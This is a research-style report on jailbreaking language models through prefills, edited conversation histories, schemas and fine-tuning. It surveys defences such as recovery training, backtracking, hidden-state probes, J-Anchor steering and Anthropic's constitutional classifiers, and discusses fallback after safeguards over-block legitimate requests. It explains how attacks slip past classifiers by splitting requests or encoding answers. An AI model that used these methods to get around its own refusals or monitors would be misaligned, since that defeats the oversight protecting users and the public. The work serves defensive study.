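Removing private data is harder to replace. If a user pastes a password into the conversation, deleting it from the visible message is not enough, because the model may have repeated it in reasoning that nobody outside Anthropic can read. Anthropic tells developers to also remove every thinking block after the data first appears, so the model loses reasoning that had nothing to do with the password.

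Developers already had a financial reason to leave earlier messages alone. Providers can cache the beginning of a conversation so that reprocessing it costs less. Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* explains that this works only if the beginning matches that of a recent request byte for byte. On Fable 5.2, a million input tokens cost $8 normally and $0.20 from the cache, so a history of 50,000 tokens costs 40 cents to process afresh and one cent to reuse. A developer whose program edited the first message at every turn was already paying the higher price, though this was easy to miss. With the prefix check, the same edit causes an error.

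### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI ties at least some encrypted reasoning to the customer's organisation, and did so before the August study. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) work on LiteLLM, software that distributes requests among AI services. In February they reported that follow-up requests failed when LiteLLM sent them through a different organisation's account. According to the error message, the organisation recorded in the encrypted content did not match the one making the request. In *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported getting the same error after switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key during a coding session.

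These reports are hard to reconcile with Green's finding in May that blocks from one OpenAI account worked in another. OpenAI may have applied the check only to some accounts or some ways of reaching its models, but none of the reports shows whether it did. An organisation check also would not detect an edited message within a customer's own conversation.

Google requires developers to return thought signatures exactly as they received them. Google's *Thought signatures* states that Gemini 3 models return an error if a signature is missing during function calling. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* says this stricter rule is meant to improve performance, and exempts one image model from it. The rule is meant to ensure that the model has its earlier reasoning when it continues a task, not to detect changes to the surrounding messages.

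A search found no document from OpenAI or Google that describes a check like Anthropic's on the whole earlier conversation. Panfilov and colleagues could no longer repeat their results at either company. Both companies may have added such a check without announcing it, but tying blocks to an account or a model could also explain this.

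## Defences inside and outside the model, 2024 to 2026

Many providers keep prefilling, schemas and editable histories because developers rely on them. To defend a model that has these features, its developer can train it to refuse even partway through a reply, correct its internal state while it writes, or run a separate classifier over the exchange. Researchers tested all three defences between 2024 and 2026. Only the effects of training are included when someone downloads the model's parameters.

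### Training a model to recover

Ordinary safety training lacks replies that start to help and then refuse, so Qi and colleagues made some. They paired each harmful request with the first k tokens of a harmful answer, then trained the model to follow those tokens with a refusal. For the toy model that declines to write poems, an example might contain a request for a poem about a heron, the words "The heron waits beside", and then "I'm sorry, but I don't write poems."

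To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary instructions and minimised

loss = 0.2 × average of −ln P(r | x, h₁…hₖ) + 0.8 × average of −ln P(y | u)

In this formula, u is an ordinary instruction and y is the model's reply to it before the new training. The first term rewards recovery and the second discourages any other change. In half of the recovery examples k was zero, as in ordinary refusal training, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers used 256 harmful examples and started from the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat because its original training process is not public.

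| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for an added string (GCG) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

A small change at each token can produce an effect of this size. In the earlier toy case, a prefilled model had a 2% chance of declining at each token, so it declined within 20 tokens about 33% of the time. If training raised the chance per token to 20%, that figure would rise to about 99%.

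The training made Llama only slightly less useful for ordinary tasks. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred Llama's replies 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after.

The prefill results don't show whether the defence holds beyond the lengths used in training, because the longest prefill tested had 40 tokens and the training covered up to 100. GCG, which tunes its added string to the model under attack, still succeeded on nearly a fifth of the requests. The test used GCG's usual objective, which is to make an agreeable opening likely, but an attacker who knew about the training could target a longer stretch of the answer.

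Later tests found that this kind of protection wears off. Zhang and colleagues found that recovery training protected models only at shallow depths. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* describes another method for deepening safety training. After Qwen3-8B was trained with this method, prefills still succeeded on 44.5% of 384 requests. That was far lower than the 69.3% to 73.4% for other methods of preserving safety, but only slightly lower than the 47.4% for a comparison model whose safety training had not been weakened. The model without the new training reasoned about safety in 145 of its prefilled replies, but 136 of those were harmful, typically because the reasoning came after the harmful content.

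*ShallowDefend* reports a similar limit for its model, which assesses each request before replying. The researchers forced the model to decide to refuse, but then prefilled the start of a harmful answer. On Llama, protection stayed high for short prefills and declined gradually as they got longer. On Qwen3, the training added little, and with longer prefills the trained and untrained models behaved alike. The method assumes that an attacker controls only the user's turns, so it doesn't cover users who can write the assistant's text.

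### Taking back what the model has written

Recovery training leaves the harmful opening in the reply, but *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) describes a model that can withdraw it. When the model detects that it has begun an unsafe answer, it produces a special reset token and starts again. The abandoned text stays in its context during the second attempt, which can help it write a safer answer. The software deletes everything up to and including the token before returning the reply. The model may reset only once per reply, but the second attempts were almost always safe.

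Developers typically train this behaviour by showing the model unsafe openings followed by the reset token and a refusal. They exclude the unsafe words from the loss, so the model learns to react to them without learning to write them.

If only the last six words of a 400-word reply are objectionable, starting again needlessly discards the other 394. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes going back only as far as the offending passage and replacing it. Developers can disable backtracking or adjust its frequency for each type of content. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) shortens the procedure further. The model specifies the type of violation and the number of tokens to remove, so it does not have to write out the passage again.

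Retraction has two weaknesses in an API that offers low-level controls. A strict output grammar would exclude the reset token, just as it would exclude a written apology, unless the provider made an exception for the token. If the provider streams the reply word by word, the user receives the text before the model withdraws it.

### Checking again partway through

A model that refuses reliably at the start of a turn could make that judgement again later. Zhang and colleagues, who had restored refusals by inserting the marker that opens an assistant turn, also examined the model's hidden states at that marker. They took samples every 25 tokens in replies of up to 500 tokens and trained a probe on 600,000 examples. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to separate as the model wrote more, so its recognition of harm strengthened. The signal was much clearer at an inserted marker than at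 the last ordinary word.

One version of the Any-Depth Alignment defence inserts the marker at intervals and stops the reply if the model starts to refuse. Another applies the probe to the hidden state at the marker. Neither changes the model's parameters.

### How J-Anchor restores a refusal

Yang and colleagues built a defence, J-Anchor, on their finding that a prefill weakens the refusal signal faster than the harm signal. J-Anchor works continuously instead of at intervals. Once the model began to write its own text, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones. They concluded that a defence should keep the refusal signal at the strength it had before the prefill.

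The method relies on the Jacobian lens, which converts a hidden state from the middle of the model into scores for words in its vocabulary. The researchers defined a refusal signal by words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harm signal by words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They measured each signal in standard deviations from its average in harmless conversations, so a score of zero equals that average.

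J-Anchor first takes both scores at the assistant marker, before the model processes any prefilled text. If neither is high enough, it does nothing for the rest of the reply. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal:

target = ρ × max(refusal score at the marker, harm score at the marker)

The strength ρ was 2 or 3, depending on the model. At each prefilled token, J-Anchor adds the difference between the target and the current refusal score to the hidden state. The full method does this for several refusal directions in many layers. For example, if the scores at the marker are 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for harm, and ρ is 2, the target is 3. If the refusal score has dropped to 0.4 after ten prefilled tokens, J-Anchor adds 2.6 standard deviations. Once the model is writing its own text, J-Anchor adjusts the hidden state only if the refusal score falls below its original 1.5.

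Yang and colleagues tested four open-weight models with a stock opening and with the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer that another model had written. The table gives success rates on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

| Model | Stock opening | With J-Anchor | 500-token opening | With J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
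| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 11.5% |

Older methods that push the model towards refusal did much worse. With AlphaSteer, one of the better ones, 89.8% of the 500-token attacks on Llama still succeeded.

The side effects on ordinary use were moderate and varied between models. On XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate did not change and Gemma's rose from 12.0% to 16.0%. Scores on two sets of 100 mathematics problems changed by at most three points in either direction, too little to distinguish from chance.

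Whether J-Anchor or Any-Depth Alignment makes Gemma refuse more safe requests depends on the judge used to count refusals. By the main judge, the probe version of Any-Depth Alignment made Gemma refuse 60.4% of the safe XSTest requests, nearly four times J-Anchor's rate. By a second judge, the rates were 12.8% for Any-Depth Alignment and 15.6% for J-Anchor. J-Anchor was the better defence against prefills on Gemma by either judge, while both methods stopped nearly all prefills on Llama.

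These tests do not include an attacker who knew about J-Anchor. Every request received the same stock opening or a single long one, neither written to defeat the defence. J-Anchor also depends on the model registering a risk before the reply begins. If a user splits a harmful request between a message and a schema, the scores at the marker might be too low to activate the defence.

### Fading refusal and ordinary continuation

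Yang and colleagues attribute the model's compliance to its fading refusal signal, while Kwon attributes it mainly to ordinary continuation of the text. The two accounts are compatible. A model continuing a sentence that agrees to a request is unlikely to predict words such as "sorry", so its refusal signal should fade. On this reading, the fading is an internal sign of ordinary continuation rather than a separate cause of compliance.

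Kwon restored the harm signal early in the reply and recovered 42% of refusals on one small model, while J-Anchor restored the refusal signal and stopped nearly every attack on most of the models tested. If models represent harm and refusal separately, as earlier research found, restoring the refusal signal is the more direct repair. But J-Anchor also changes far more of the model, acting at every prefilled position and in nearly half of the layers. Kwon had found refusal spread widely through the model's internal states, with no compact component to repair, so a broad correction might work better whichever signal it restored.

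J-Anchor's success does not show that fading refusal causes the compliance, because pushing a model hard enough towards refusal will make it refuse whatever its original reason for complying. Yang and colleagues checked for this by pushing the hidden states in random directions instead. On three models, between 34.5% and 80.5% of attacks still succeeded, so the direction mattered. On Gemma, the random pushes cut the success rate to 0.3%, almost as low as with J-Anchor. Kwon had seen something similar in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which abandoned the prefill and refused after almost any large disturbance. In some models, then, the prefill's effect may be easy to disrupt without restoring anything in particular.

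### What a classifier receives

A classifier outside the model does not continue the reply, so an agreeable opening does not influence it the way it influences the model. The classifier's effectiveness depends on which text the provider passes to it.

| What the classifier receives | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The latest user message | An openly harmful request | Anything in the schema, the prefill or earlier turns |
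| Everything the developer sent | Harmful text in any part of the request | A request divided into harmless-looking parts |
| The model's new text | A plainly harmful answer, whichever feature produced it | Meaning that depends on the request or the prefill |
| Request and reply together | Harm that appears only when the two are combined | Harm that is still disguised in the combination |

Each interface feature creates a different blind spot for classifiers. A logit bias is a list of numbers, so a classifier that reads only text will find nothing in it, though the biased reply can still be checked. An edited history may end with "Yes, please", which is harmless by itself. With a prefill, the model does not write the start of the answer. If a developer prefills "To turn hydrangeas blue, give them" and the model adds "acidic soil", a classifier that receives only the last two words cannot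 determine what the soil is for.

The output check must also cover every channel. In 2024 tests by Wu and colleagues, Google's filter did not act on function arguments, and harmful text passed through them.

Checking the output is the most general defence against these features, because they change how the model arrives at a harmful answer but usually leave the answer readable. It works best when the classifier also receives the request.

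### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's version of this defence. The company wrote a constitution, a list of the kinds of content to allow and forbid, and used it to generate synthetic training examples. One classifier checked the input, and another checked the output as the model wrote it and could stop a reply partway through. The output classifier was the main defence against known jailbreaks, while the input classifier screened for attempts to evade the output classifier.

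Using separate classifiers for requests and responses left a gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scattered a request through harmless material or had the model answer in a private code. The output classifier had no access to the request, so it could not always interpret the code. Such disguises can also worsen the model's answers. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

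Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This increased the compute required by half, so they put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it and passed on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe on the model's own hidden states. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed those states. For a mid-sized open-weight model, the researchers estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

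The probe resembles the ones that Kwon and Zhang and colleagues used, but the system uses its reading to stop a reply instead of changing it. To avoid false alarms from a single odd word, the researchers averaged its readings over neighbouring tokens. For exchanges that the probe flags, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination did better than either part alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

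Testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the original pair | High-risk attacks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
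| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs less to run. It also blocks about 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the system that Anthropic first published. Its false alarm rate is presumably lower still, because some of the blocked requests were harmful.

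The gain in robustness is less certain because the testers found so few attacks. If the final system were as weak as the one before it, testers would still have found at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. The questions and reward scheme also changed between systems. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

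Anthropic's own staff produced all of this evidence, and they did not break down the main results by interface feature. The results show that the classifiers are hard to bypass in general, but they give only indirect evidence of how the classifiers handle a prefill or an invented turn. OpenAI also uses two stages, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage detects sensitive topics, such as biology, rather than jailbreak attempts.

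### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are close to a controlled comparison because they have identical parameters but different safeguards. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and frontier AI development.

The added safeguards made no measurable difference on direct requests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 96.94% of harmful requests and Mythos 5 to 97.09%, a gap smaller than the margin of error. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests and Mythos 5 refused 0.03%. The test covered 16 policy areas, most of which the new classifiers don't cover. The model also already refused nearly every harmful request, so extra classifiers could add little unless someone got past those refusals.

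Anthropic ran a small behavioural audit with the safeguards on. It had about 440 investigations per model, compared with about 2,900 in the main audit, and used one AI investigator that could take at most 50 actions. All the scenarios involved misuse. Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse overall than Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also ran behind their usual classifiers.

The audit did not isolate the effect of the safeguards because it left out Mythos 5. Comparing Fable 5's scores with Mythos 5's in the main audit would mix that effect with differences in the scenarios and investigators. In more than half of the conversations, a block passed Fable 5's request to Opus 4.8, so the scores reflect both models. Anthropic's written summary gives only the overall result, not how far the classifiers made up for the model's weakness to invented turns. In its launch announcement, Anthropic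 inferred that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model is the same.

Tests on cyberattacks are more informative about the classifiers. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to build working attacks on a browser component, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. In another test, an automated attacker could rewind the conversation after a block and split its task into smaller pieces. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. Fable 5 is more capable than either Opus model, so a lack of ability does not explain the difference.

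A public competition to jailbreak Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. But participants had no API access and could not rewind a conversation after a block, so the competition was a weak test of attacks that edit the conversation history. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a way to get Fable 5 to answer single harmful questions. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes complete several steps of a longer attack, but could not reliably complete a whole one.

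### Fallback after a block

A strict classifier also blocks legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that it prioritized robustness and broad coverage over precision to release Fable 5 sooner. Fallback reduces the harm from these mistakes because another model answers the blocked request.

Anthropic's apps automatically fall back to the newest Opus model and notify the user. In the developer API, fallback is off by default, so developers must turn it on or resend the request themselves. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back and offer no choice.

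Suppose a teacher asks Fable 5 how a famous computer worm of the 1980s spread, and the cybersecurity classifier blocks the question. Fallback sends the question to Opus 4.8, so the teacher gets an answer, perhaps a slightly worse one, rather than nothing. A blocked harmful request also goes to Opus 4.8, but that model has its own refusals and classifiers and is less able to help. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers intervened so consistently.

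Fallback makes the second model's refusals matter, because Opus 4.8 may receive a conversation that someone has already manipulated, and its classifiers are less strict. In the main audit, however, Opus 4.8 resisted invented turns better than Mythos 5 did.

By September, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 blocked fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards were still more likely to intervene than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic kept them stricter because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks.

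### What remains for open-weight models

Someone who runs an open-weight model can delete the classifier, skip the repeated checks at the assistant marker and switch off J-Anchor, because all three are software outside the model's parameters. There is also no provider to supply a fallback model.

Training remains a defence, and recovery training makes the easiest attack less effective. FAR.AI's prefill attacks eventually worked on nearly every recent open-weight model it tested, so developers have either not used this training widely or not made it strong enough.

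Users can also train the model themselves. Qi and colleagues trained the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The training most changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens, which were also the predictions that safety training had changed most. Their recovery-trained version was harder to corrupt in several tests but still vulnerable.

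They also designed a form of further training that limits how far those first predictions can move. Training on the same kind of harmful examples produced a rate of 4.6% with this method, compared with 88.9% with ordinary training. A hosted provider can require this method for customers who adapt its models through a training service, but someone who has the parameters can use any method.

A model that recovers from a bad opening is still safer with users who will not take the trouble to retrain it. Companies that host open-weight models can protect them further because they control the software and, like any other provider, can run J-Anchor or a classifier. Those defences apply only while customers use the company's service instead of downloading the same model.
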